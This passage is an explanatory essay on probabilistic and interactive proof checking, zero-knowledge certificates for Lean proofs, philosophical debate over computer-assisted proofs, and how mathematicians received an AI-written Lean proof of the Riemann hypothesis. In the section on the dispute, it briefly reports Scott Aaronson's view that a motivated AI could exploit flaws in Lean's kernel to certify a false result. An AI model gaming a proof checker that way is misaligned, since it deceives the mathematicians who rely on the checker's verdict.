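In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), Babai, Fortnow and colleagues showed how to put any formal proof into a form, which they called transparent, that can be checked without being read in full. Their examples of proofs too large for one person to check were those of the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. A correct transparent proof always passes their check, which is randomised. If a file passes in more than 1% of the possible random runs, the theorem has a correct proof, and a program can recover one from the file. Any file offered as proof of a false theorem therefore passes at most 1% of the time.

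The theorem's statement must also be encoded with an error-correcting code. Otherwise the file could contain a valid proof of a slightly different statement, and a checker that reads only a small part of the file would probably miss the difference.

A computer still has to process the whole proof to rewrite it, but nobody has to trust that computer. Babai and colleagues imagined one reliable PC monitoring a group of supercomputers with unreliable software and untested hardware.

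Later researchers reduced the amount of reading further. In a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, the checker always accepts a correct proof, and it accepts any file offered as proof of a false statement with at most some fixed probability (*Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds*, 2026). By the PCP theorem of 1992, which builds on Arora and Safra's *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs*, a program can rewrite any formal proof so that the checker reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is, and accepts a false statement at most half the time.

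Repeating the check with new random choices quickly shrinks the chance of being fooled:

| Number of checks | If each misses a false theorem half the time | If each misses it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 10^10 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 1 in 10^40 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^200 |

The 1991 construction lengthens a proof of length *N* to at most about *N*^(1+ε), where ε can be any positive number. A smaller ε limits this growth but makes each check slower, because the checking time is a power of log *N* and the exponent grows like 1/ε. Suppose the exponent is exactly 1/ε and there are no other hidden constants. For the Riemann file, ε = 1/2 would give checks of about 1,500 steps but a file of 43 petabytes. With ε = 1/10, the file would be only about 15 times its original size, but a check would take about 8 × 10^15 steps, far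 more than reading the original would take.

Irit Dinur later found a better trade-off, which *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (2024) describes. The checker reads two symbols, and the proof grows only by a factor of some power of log *N*. Dinur's checker catches a false statement with a fixed but possibly small probability. The 2024 paper makes the chance of missing a false statement as small as desired, but it requires a larger alphabet.

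For now, mathematicians have little need for this. As Sutherland found, an ordinary kernel can read the whole Riemann proof in 28 minutes.

### Interactive proofs

A checker can also ask the prover questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has limited time but can make random choices. The idea goes back to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the mid-1980s, according to MIT lecture notes.

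The sum-check protocol is the standard example. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 3*xy* + *x* + 2*y*. The prover claims that the values of *g* add up to 9 when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. This is true, because the four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6. Both sides work modulo 101, so they keep only remainders on division by 101. An honest run goes like this:

1. The prover adds the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 but leaves *x* open, which gives 5*X* + 2. The verifier puts in *X* = 0 and *X* = 1 and gets 2 + 7 = 9, as claimed.
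2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 10. Since 5 × 10 + 2 = 52, the prover must now show that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 52.
3. The prover sends *g*(10, *Y*), which is 32*Y* + 10. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 10 + 42 = 52.
4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 20. The prover's formula gives 650, which leaves remainder 44. The verifier calculates *g*(10, 20) directly, also gets 44, and accepts.

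Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. The true formula, 5*X* + 2, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send another, such as 6*X* + 2, which gives 2 + 8 = 10. When the verifier picks 10, this formula gives 62, but the true value is 52. The prover must lie again, perhaps by sending 42*Y* + 10, which gives 10 + 52 = 62. When the verifier picks 20, that formula gives 850, which leaves a remainder of 42. The verifier's own calculation gives 44, so it rejects the claim.

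The prover's false claim goes undetected only if a random number falls where a false line meets the true one. Two different lines meet at no more than one of the 101 points, so the chance is at most 1/101 in each round and 2/101, or just under 2%, overall. Five independent runs reduce it to about 3 in a billion. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, gives the general bound as the sum of the highest powers of each variable, divided by the size of the number system, so a larger prime also reduces the error.

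With two variables, it is easier to add the four values directly. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 values, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of *g*. The verifier can use this method to check that no assignment satisfies a list of clauses. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*, and the whole list becomes the product of its clauses. This product is 1 if an assignment satisfies every clause and 0 if it doesn't, so its sum over all assignments is the number of satisfying assignments. The prover has to show that this sum is 0, modulo a prime larger than the number of assignments. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the chance of error is at most about 3 in 10^26.

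Nobody has found short certificates for all claims of this kind, and if they always existed, NP would equal coNP. Interactive proofs also exist for a broader range of claims. In 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the sum-check method, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex on a board of any size. A written proof may need to include a reply to every possible move, but the conversation with the prover stays short.

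This could even help Ulphia, the imagined doubter who wants to know whether Peano arithmetic has a contradiction within *n* symbols. A powerful enough prover could convince Ulphia in time polynomial in *n* that it has none, and Ulphia would need to accept only some basic algebra and the randomness of the questions. But with known methods, the prover would have to add up exponentially many terms, which no real computer could do for large *n*.

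### Short certificates for Lean theorems

Cryptography can turn a spot check into a short file that anyone can check without asking questions. Micali, in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, concludes that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. In outline, the method works like this:

1. The prover rewrites the proof in a form suitable for spot checks and computes a short fingerprint that depends on every symbol.
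2. A scrambling function turns the fingerprint into a list of positions to check. The prover cannot choose the positions or change the proof afterwards without changing the fingerprint.
3. The certificate contains the fingerprint, the symbols at those positions and some data showing that they match it.

A cheat could keep altering a false proof until the positions being checked happened to miss every error. If each attempt has a 1 in 2^128 chance of succeeding, this takes around 3 × 10^38 attempts. So certificates for false statements exist, but finding one should be infeasible. Because false statements can have certificates, these certificates don't contradict the lower bounds on proof length, which apply to systems in which false statements have no proofs.

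zkPi, a system by Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024), produces such certificates for Lean theorems. They are also zero-knowledge, meaning that they reveal nothing about the proof except that it exists. This is useful if, for example, a company wants to show that secret software is safe. zkPi supports only part of Lean, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, tried running the existing checker nanoda inside a virtual machine that certifies its own execution. For the theorem that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*, they got these results:

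| | Size | Time to check | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean proof | 61 kilobytes | 2.6 milliseconds | not applicable |
| Certificate without zero knowledge | 5.6 megabytes | 135 milliseconds | 2 minutes |
| Compressed zero-knowledge certificate | 4 kilobytes | 276 milliseconds | 16 minutes |

For a theorem this easy, running Lean is about 100 times faster than checking the compressed certificate. But the certificate was about 4 kilobytes for all three theorems tested, so checking it could save a great deal of time on a huge proof. The obstacle is producing the certificate, since even the uncompressed version took about 46,000 times as long to make as Lean took to check the proof. At that ratio, certifying the 28-minute check of the Riemann proof would take about two and a half years, even before allowing for the 80 threads that the check used.

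Ix, a more ambitious Lean project, aims for certificates of about 1 kilobyte that take under a tenth of a second to check, even for the whole of Mathlib. Its developers point out that one common type of certificate takes up 256 bytes, compared with the 262 characters of the Latin note in which Fermat said the margin was too small for his proof. They also warn that the software is at an early stage and that nobody should use it yet.

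A certificate shows only that a particular program accepted a particular input. Wang and colleagues describe how Google used one to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a type of encryption, without revealing the algorithm. The security firm Trail of Bits then exploited bugs in Google's code to make a valid certificate for an even faster algorithm, which the firm did not have. The version of nanoda that accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture could also have produced a valid certificate for that disproof. If the proof is secret, nobody else can run it through a second kernel.

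### Is probabilistic evidence a proof?

Philosophers have debated this question mainly with a simpler example, the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. The test picks random numbers below *n* and does a quick calculation with each. If *n* is prime, every number passes. If *n* is composite, at most a quarter do, so the chance that 20 random numbers all pass is less than 1 in 10^12. Mathematicians use the test in cryptography but do not accept it as a proof that a number is prime.

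Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looked for a goal of inquiry that would justify mathematicians' refusal to accept randomized primality tests as proofs. He found no satisfying one and concluded that there may be none. Reliability does not justify the refusal, because trial division, which divides *n* by every number up to √*n*, counts as a proof but takes so many more calculations that a mistake can be more likely than a wrong answer from the randomized test. Understanding does not justify it either, because mathematicians accept trial division even though it gives hardly any insight into why a number is prime.

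In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) accepts all of this but proposes another criterion. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting the author or knowing how the author produced them. Anyone can recheck such a proof later, for instance if standards of rigour change.

A written record of the random test fails this requirement because a reader cannot tell whether the test numbers were chosen at random. For 91, the test asks whether *b*^45 leaves remainder 1 or 90 on division by 91. Of the numbers from 1 to 90, 18 pass, including 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. Five random choices would all pass only about once in 3,000 attempts. But an author could list those five, say that they were random, and report strong evidence that 91 is prime, although 91 = 7 × 13. *More on conclusiveness of proofs* (Fallis, 1997)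 quotes Randy Pollack making the same objection on a mailing list: "I must watch you flip the coins". Agreeing on a fixed list of test numbers does not fully solve the problem, because an author who can choose *n* could look for a composite number that passes for every number on the list.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can run the test with their own random numbers, just as readers of an ordinary proof fill in gaps in their own ways. One may confirm that 3/10 is less than 4/13 by cross-multiplying, another by converting to decimals. Easwaran had already answered this point, arguing that a repeated random test transfers evidence, as a repeated experiment does, but not the same argument. Fallis later argued, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, that the benefits of transferability do not justify rejecting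 probabilistic proofs completely.

Fallis and Easwaran disagree more about the random test than about transparent proofs. Fallis thinks a spot check with a 1 in 10^30 chance of error should be good enough, and that it is much more reliable than a referee. Easwaran thinks a report that the spot check succeeded is not a proof, because readers must trust that the choices were random. But if the author publishes the whole file, readers can make their own random choices, or avoid randomness by recovering the complete formal proof and checking every step. Easwaran, though, considers a proof that only a computer can get through a borderline case.

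The record of an interactive proof is less useful, because it gives only the person who chose the verifier's numbers a reason to believe the result. Suppose a dishonest prover in the sum-check example knows that the verifier's first number will be 0. The prover can claim a sum of 10, send 6*X* + 2, which has the correct value at 0, and then answer honestly. Every check succeeds, and the record looks just like the record of a true claim.

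Certificates like zkPi's partly meet Easwaran's requirement. Everyone can check the same file without trusting the author, which was the point of the requirement. But readers have to rely on the unproved assumption that nobody can find a certificate for a false statement, and they have no steps to consider. A 4-kilobyte certificate of the Riemann proof would be much shorter than any known proof of the theorem, but if it were zero-knowledge, even an expert could learn nothing from it about the argument.

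## Can anyone know a theorem whose proof nobody understands?

Most mathematicians know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without understanding its proof, because they trust specialists who have read it. When mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof in November 2026, no specialist had read it in full. Since Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, philosophers have debated whether such acceptance counts as mathematical knowledge.

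### The four-colour theorem as an experiment

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's proof differed in kind from earlier ones. Earlier proofs were surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could work through them from beginning to end and check them. Nobody could do this with the computer's calculations about reducible configurations. Tymoczko's argument goes roughly like this:

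1. Mathematicians know that the four-colour theorem is true.
2. Their reasons include a computer's output, which no person can check by hand.
3. They trust this output because they have evidence that the machine and its program work. That evidence comes from physics, engineering and testing.
4. So their knowledge of the theorem rests partly on experience, like the result of a laboratory experiment.

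Philosophers call knowledge a posteriori if it rests on experience and a priori if it doesn't. Mathematics was the standard example of a priori knowledge. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who calls the four-colour result a theorem has changed the meaning of "proof". Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that the proof's length mattered less to Tymoczko than its challenge to common assumptions about how proofs give knowledge.

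Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician of genius. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs. Later he announces some results without proof, saying that the proof is too long to include but that he has checked it. His prestige is so great that other mathematicians accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" has the same role in an argument as "Simon says". We have better grounds for trusting computers, but those grounds are the evidence in step 3.

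Two replies appeared the following year. Paul Teller argued that we need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken found a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Teller's position avoids an odd consequence of Tymoczko's, that whether something is a proof can depend on how long its readers live. The original Riemann proof has 17.4 million lines, which would take someone about 145 years to read at one line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. If proofs must be surveyable, that file would be a proof only for readers who lived far longer than we do.

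But Teller's reply deals only with the meaning of "proof". Even if the computer has found a proof in the old sense, we still have to know that it has, and steps 2 to 4 are about how we know that.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the four-colour theorem depends on experience but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a calculation, they pointed out, assumes four things:

- The method of calculation is mathematically sound.
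- The program, or set of instructions, carries out that method.
- The person or machine followed the instructions correctly.
- The reported result is the one they actually got.

Mathematics can establish the first, and sometimes the second, but the other two are facts about a particular person or machine at a particular time. This applies to pencil-and-paper calculations as well as computer ones. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, we can form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, then multiply 50 by 101 to get 5,050. The pairing is pure reasoning, but whoever does the multiplication has to do it correctly. If Detlefsen and Luker are right, a great deal of ordinary mathematics is partly a posteriori.

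A defender of Tymoczko could answer that someone who multiplies 101 by 50 sees why each step is right and doesn't first need evidence that they are good at arithmetic. This is convincing for two-line calculations but less so for long ones. By page 300 of a proof, readers no longer have page 1 in mind, so they rely on their memory or notes as evidence that they checked it.

### Can relying on a computer be a priori?

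In 1998 Tyler Burge used this dependence on memory to argue against step 4. He observed that experience can give us access to an argument without being evidence for its conclusion. We need our eyes to read Euclid's proof, but the ink on the page is not evidence about primes. Similarly, someone who relies on a lemma they proved an hour ago does not add the premise that their memory is usually accurate, and relying on memory does not make the proof any less a priori.

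Burge extended this to other people. He held that we are entitled to accept what someone presents as true if we understand it and have no stronger reason for doubt. We don't first have to collect statistics on how often people tell the truth. He argued that the same can hold for computers, since they also give us intelligible results and their reliability comes from the reasoning of the people who designed them. Knowledge gained from a computer can therefore be a priori, although it is fallible.

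Many philosophers reject the step about other people because they think we need evidence that a source is reliable before we can learn from it. Even if Burge is right, his account applies only partly to the Riemann proof. Reasons for doubt can cancel the entitlement, and one arose for AI-written Lean proofs in July 2026, when Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The checks by several kernels removed that doubt, but running them meant testing software. The entitlement also covers only what the recipient understands. A number theorist understands the two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis and can accept it on this basis, but doing so doesn't give them any understanding of the proof.

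A calculation repeated on dozens of machines is more trustworthy than one person's long calculation by hand, whether or not its result counts as a posteriori knowledge.

### What it takes to survey a proof

Tymoczko took the idea of surveyability from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who required proofs to be *übersichtlich* ("surveyable" or "perspicuous"). Enayat explains that people must be able to reproduce such a proof and tell whether the result is the same proof, but it need not be short or easy.

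Wittgenstein criticised Bertrand Russell's attempt to base arithmetic on logic. If we write numbers as rows of strokes, adding seven-digit numbers requires a formula with millions of symbols. To check that we had copied it correctly, we would have to count the strokes, and so rely on the arithmetic that the formula was supposed to justify.

The Riemann code passes one version of this test, since dozens of people compiled it and got identical files. But the files are too large to compare by eye, so they used computers to check that the copies matched. Whether this satisfies Wittgenstein depends on if a person must recognise the match unaided.

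Wittgenstein also distinguished proofs from experiments. If we repeat an experiment and get a different result, we may have learned something about the world, but if this happens with a calculation, we conclude that we made a mistake. Secco and Pereira (2017) examine how this distinction entered the four-colour debate and argue that some of the supposed problems disappear if the distinction is applied differently.

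The same computer run can be used as a calculation or as an experiment. If one machine had rejected the Riemann proof while all the others accepted it, people would have looked for a fault in that machine, so they were treating the run as a calculation. When Lean accepted the disproof of the Collatz conjecture, they learned nothing about the conjecture and took the result as information about Lean's kernel, so they were treating the run as an experiment on the software.

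O. Bradley Bassler made a further distinction in 2006. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each of its steps, in some order. It is globally surveyable if a person can take in the whole as something that makes sense. The terms are useful here because the two properties have changed separately since the Riemann proof appeared:

- **Local:** Any Lean user can open one of the original files and follow a lemma, but checking all of them would take more than a lifetime. At a line a minute, the 76,000 lines of the compact edition would take about 160 working days, not counting Mathlib. One determined person could do that.
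- **Global:** People can now see the plan of the argument without having checked it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, lists a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Michael Rubinstein and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, which states exactly which steps it takes on trust.

Someone could work through all 76,000 lines without understanding the overall plan, just as they could check every clause of a machine proof about the mutilated chessboard without noticing the idea behind it.

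### What understanding adds

Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that he can reject the claim that 131 times 137 is four million without a calculator, because two odd numbers never have an even product. A calculator gives the right answer, 17,947, but doesn't explain why it has to be odd. For Buzzard, understanding a result means grasping the idea behind it well enough to regenerate the result from that idea.

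Philosophers have not agreed on what it means to understand a proof. An essay in Boston Review quotes two recent proposals. One defines understanding as the ability to reconstruct the plan underlying a proof, and the other defines it as the abilities needed to reason successfully. Both definitions allow for partial understanding. For example, a reader of Rubinstein's guide can reconstruct the last stages of the Riemann proof but not its central estimate.

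William Thurston, a leading 20th-century geometer, wrote in a 1994 essay that the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected mathematicians' desire to understand the proof as well as know the result, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* quotes Thurston's later summary of this view: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

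Thurston drew his evidence from his own career. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. He published some of them in the usual style, but readers struggled to absorb the thinking behind them. Within a few years, most other mathematicians had left the subject, and some advised their students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought, and a large community carried the work on.

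This is one person's account of one subject, and people may also leave a field because its best problems have been solved. But nobody had doubted that Thurston's theorems were true. If his explanation is right, correct results that others cannot understand may reduce the number of people who know a subject.

Yehuda Rav argued in 1999 that proofs, more than theorems, carry mathematical knowledge, because they contain methods, constructions and connections to other problems. He imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that tells any mathematician at once whether a statement is true. We could learn from it whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nothing else. Failed attempts to prove the conjecture have given number theorists methods for counting primes, which they use on many other problems.

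Unlike PYTHIAGORA, the Riemann code contains an argument as well as an answer. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to families of number fields, although the extension still depends on three published theorems. So the proof contains methods in Rav's sense, and others have already used them. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, argues that a good paper conveys why the author chose the problem and which steps could be strengthened or moved to another theory, and that machine-generated scripts still leave this out. Axiom's result suggests that people with the right tools can, with effort, recover some of this from the code.

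Formal code need not be opaque either. Filippo Nuccio, one of Mathlib's maintainers, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people understand mathematics better by formalising it, and that their code records this understanding. His argument depends on a person having done the formalising, so it doesn't apply to code that an AI system wrote and nobody has studied.

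In 2014 the philosopher Ian Hacking described two ideals of proof that mathematicians have inherited from the 17th century. In a Cartesian proof, named after René Descartes, you see at once, or after some reflection, why the result must be true. A Leibnizian proof, named after Gottfried Leibniz, is one that anybody can check line by line, even mechanically. The colouring argument about dominoes is Cartesian. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, includes another Cartesian example, from David Bessis. If you try to picture a straight line that meets a circle in three places, the attempt convinces you that two is the maximum.

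A short textbook proof can meet both ideals, so mathematicians rarely had to choose between them. The Riemann code meets only the Leibnizian ideal. That may change, because digestion can turn a Leibnizian proof into a Cartesian one, as Tao's substitution did for much of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) describes mathematicians as used to being both telescope and astronomer. On this comparison, Claude and Lean now do the telescope's job, and mathematicians still have to work out what the picture means.

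### The dispute over the Riemann proof

The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas, so they did not claim that anyone understood it.

A day earlier, before most of the checks were finished, Scott Aaronson had bet that the proof would stand, though he was "not 100% sure" (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). He argued that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Torres instead summarises his reason as the view that a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. Aaronson also thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining faults to prove something false, but he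 saw no sign that this had happened.

The record he cites is encouraging but short. Part of it comes from Buzzard's post for Xena, which reports that three of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October have been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three came with Lean code. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so even if Lean made no difference, there would be about a one in six chance that all three retractions fell in that group. If the same mistake affected all three papers, the evidence is even weaker. The checks on the Riemann proof itself are a much better reason for confidence.

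McBurnett quotes Buzzard on the result of those checks: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Someone could still be fully confident that it is true. A person can know from a calculator that 91 is composite before finding out that it is 7 × 13.

De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They object mainly to calling the code a proof, and set aside worries about mathematicians' jobs and about AI companies that ignore the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines that researchers issued in June. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. In their view, proofs have had a special status because they provide reasons that don't depend on anybody's word. Anyone can, in principle, check a proof alone.

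The words "in principle" are hard to interpret here. If they allow a reader unlimited time, the Riemann code qualifies, because each step follows explicit rules that a person could apply. If they mean that a real person could do it, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is a doubtful case, since perhaps nobody has checked all of it. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that each part of the classification was intelligible to someone. That would be a weaker requirement than one person being able to check everything, and the Riemann proof may soon meet it.

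A proof's intelligibility is also separate from its correctness. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page claimed proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. McBurnett reports that about 90 people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. People could read and share Masullo's manuscript, but the theorem was established by Alpöge's code, which nobody could read in full.

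In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a proof can have epistemic value without being correct, meaning formalisable, and that correctness alone is not enough to give it that value. Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem fits the first claim, because later mathematicians built on his chains of colours. A formal proof from which nobody has learned anything except that the theorem is true fits the second.

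Most of the 2026 dispute is therefore not about whether people know the theorem. Aaronson and the Lean community differed slightly in confidence, and the completed checks settled that. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) treats the hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" as now confirmed. If Tymoczko was right, all of these results have also become partly a posteriori, but that is no reason to stop using them.

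De Toffoli and Duede's disagreement with the Lean community is partly about the word "proof". If both sides called the code a certificate and kept "proof" for an argument that people understand, they could agree that the Riemann hypothesis has a certificate but that its proof is incomplete. They would still disagree about whether the problem is solved once a certificate exists, and about how much credit the person or company that produced it deserves. Those are disagreements about goals, which further checks of the code could not settle.

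### Trust in code and trust in experts

Friedman believes theorems that others have checked in Lean, but he denies that he knows them in a strict sense. He calls his belief "basically an appeal to authority" and says he knows only what he has studied and convinced himself of. By that standard, few mathematicians know Fermat's Last Theorem, and perhaps nobody knows the classification of finite simple groups. The standard is demanding, but meeting it is a reasonable aim for a student. Friedman's own teachers challenged his arguments even when they already believed his conclusions, because he learned by having to defend them.

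For most people, the practical choice is between two kinds of authority:

| | Experts who read a proof | Programs that check a formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | mainly the steps that look new or doubtful | every step |
| How they fail | they miss a plausible mistake or run out of energy | a bug lets an invalid step through |
| Shared weaknesses | similar training | similar design, or the same compiler |
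| A wrongly stated theorem | they may notice it | they accept it if the proof is valid |
| Questions about the argument | they can answer them | they cannot |
| Who can repeat the check | people with years of training | anyone with a large enough computer |

The last row counts against treating a Lean check as pure testimony. McBurnett downloaded all of OpenAI's formal proofs from October and checked them himself, without claiming to understand any of them, though he could not have refereed the papers. In one respect, Lean gives outsiders more independence than a journal does, because they can rerun the check instead of relying on a referee.

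Lean also changes Tymoczko's comparison with Simon. The Martians couldn't follow Simon's brilliant reasoning and had only his track record to go on. Claude found much of the Riemann argument, but nobody has to trust Claude's track record, because it wrote the steps down and other programs checked them. People instead have to trust the checkers, which are small programs they can read. One of them, con-leche, has its own proof of soundness.

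People still have to trust other people for the rest. Experts vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and most people who believe the result have read neither that definition nor the output of any checker. They rely on reports from Sutherland, Rubinstein and the others who ran the programs. This is ordinary testimony about whether a program accepted a file, which is a simpler matter than a referee's verdict of 99% certainty.

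## How should results that nobody has read be used?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. *How OpenAI Beat Math* (Palazzolo) counts 722 papers, while Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) counts 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. The counts may differ because some results have more than one paper. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

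Referees typically spend eight to ten hours on a paper. Refereeing 722 papers would take 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or at least three years of full-time work for one person. People will want to use many of these results before anyone has read the proofs.

### Using a theorem as a black box

Someone who needs only a theorem's statement can rely on a checked proof without reading it. The Miller–Rabin primality test uses random test numbers, so a composite number can pass by luck. Gary Miller and Eric Bach showed decades ago that if the Riemann hypothesis also holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every odd composite number *n* fails for some test number below 2(ln *n*)². The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis covers these functions, so anyone can now prove that a number is prime by running all the tests up to that limit, without understanding the Lean proof. For 91, the limit is about 41, and the first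 test number, 2, already shows that 91 is composite, because 2^45 leaves remainder 57 instead of 1 or 90. A 100-digit number needs up to about 106,000 tests. Mathematicians already had other ways to prove that a number is prime, but this one is very simple.

Using the theorem as a black box does not help someone who wants to prove a similar one about other L-functions, such as those of elliptic curves. They need the method, and someone has to extract it from the code, as Axiom did for number fields. Borrowing a lemma from the paper that accompanies a Lean proof is also risky, because the code may prove a different bound from the one in the paper.

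### Releases, journals, prizes and registries

A week before OpenAI's release, nine leading mathematicians who advise AI companies as the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) published recommendations, drawing on more than 600 replies to a survey. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) leaves the usual rules in place for papers that some mathematician fully understands: post the paper, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. For results that nobody understands yet, the company has extra duties. OpenAI consulted the group and followed part of its advice:

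| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's GitHub repository, while it looks into community-hosted ones |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | 10 summaries |
| Formalise the proofs as far as possible | Lean code for many proofs, with more to follow |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | statistics on the number of problems attempted |
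| Fund human understanding, with independent nonprofits choosing the projects | a promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians cannot use. OpenAI replied that it needs these tests to develop tools for scientists.

A journal article normally has an author who vouches for it. *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026), produced by 32 mathematicians at Harvard, keeps this requirement. It says that a paper's authors should together understand it in detail, unless the paper specifies who did what, and that no formal or AI check replaces their responsibility. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, suggests a stricter test. If the authors cannot give a clear, expert-level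 talk on a result, nobody should publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

That test would probably have kept the Riemann proof out of journals when it appeared. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes an expert who found Alpöge's note incomprehensible: "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." Hexagon, a new preprint server, is more permissive. It requires a person to take responsibility for each paper, but that person can admit to understanding only part of it. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use, but Quanta Magazine reports that some authors hide theirs.

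OpenAI signs its recent results as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves both credit and responsibility for people. David Holmes, who helped write it, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally combined several roles, such as having the idea, writing the text and answering questions. A Lean check can replace an author's word that a proof is correct, but not the author's answers to questions about it. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects above all that nobody is responsible for the proof. It also says that no mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct, but later checks have largely answered that objection.

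The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Under the rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022), a solution must appear in an outlet that meets the institute's standards, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept the result. Even if a suitable journal had published the Riemann proof in December 2026, the institute could not award the prize before December 2028. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the proof historic but expects an "arduous" journey to human understanding. It concedes that the rules predate modern proof checking, but defends their concern with correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". A Lean certificate alone is therefore unlikely to win the prize, although none of the three conditions mentions understanding.

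Most mathematicians cannot tell what a Lean file proves, and registries of formal proofs address this more practical problem. Tao announced one such registry in *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new. Its template, on Lean's package index Reservoir, uses Comparator's challenge and solution files, and keeps the challenge file short so that people can read it. Authors must also declare how they automated the work and whether anyone has reviewed it. The template's default answers are invalid so that nobody leaves a misleading one in place by accident.

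Palomar only lists projects. Lean Pool also maintains them, since old code stops compiling as Lean and Mathlib change. It accepts finished projects by people or AI systems, and most are independent of one another. Tau Ceti aims instead for a single coherent library, written entirely by AI systems following plans that people have reviewed. This should make theorems easier to combine, but its developers still call the project an experiment.

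### Rewarding explanation

Tao divides work on a problem into five stages:

1. Find a proof.
2. Verify it.
3. Explain it clearly in writing.
4. Have other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. Work it into the standard theory of the subject.

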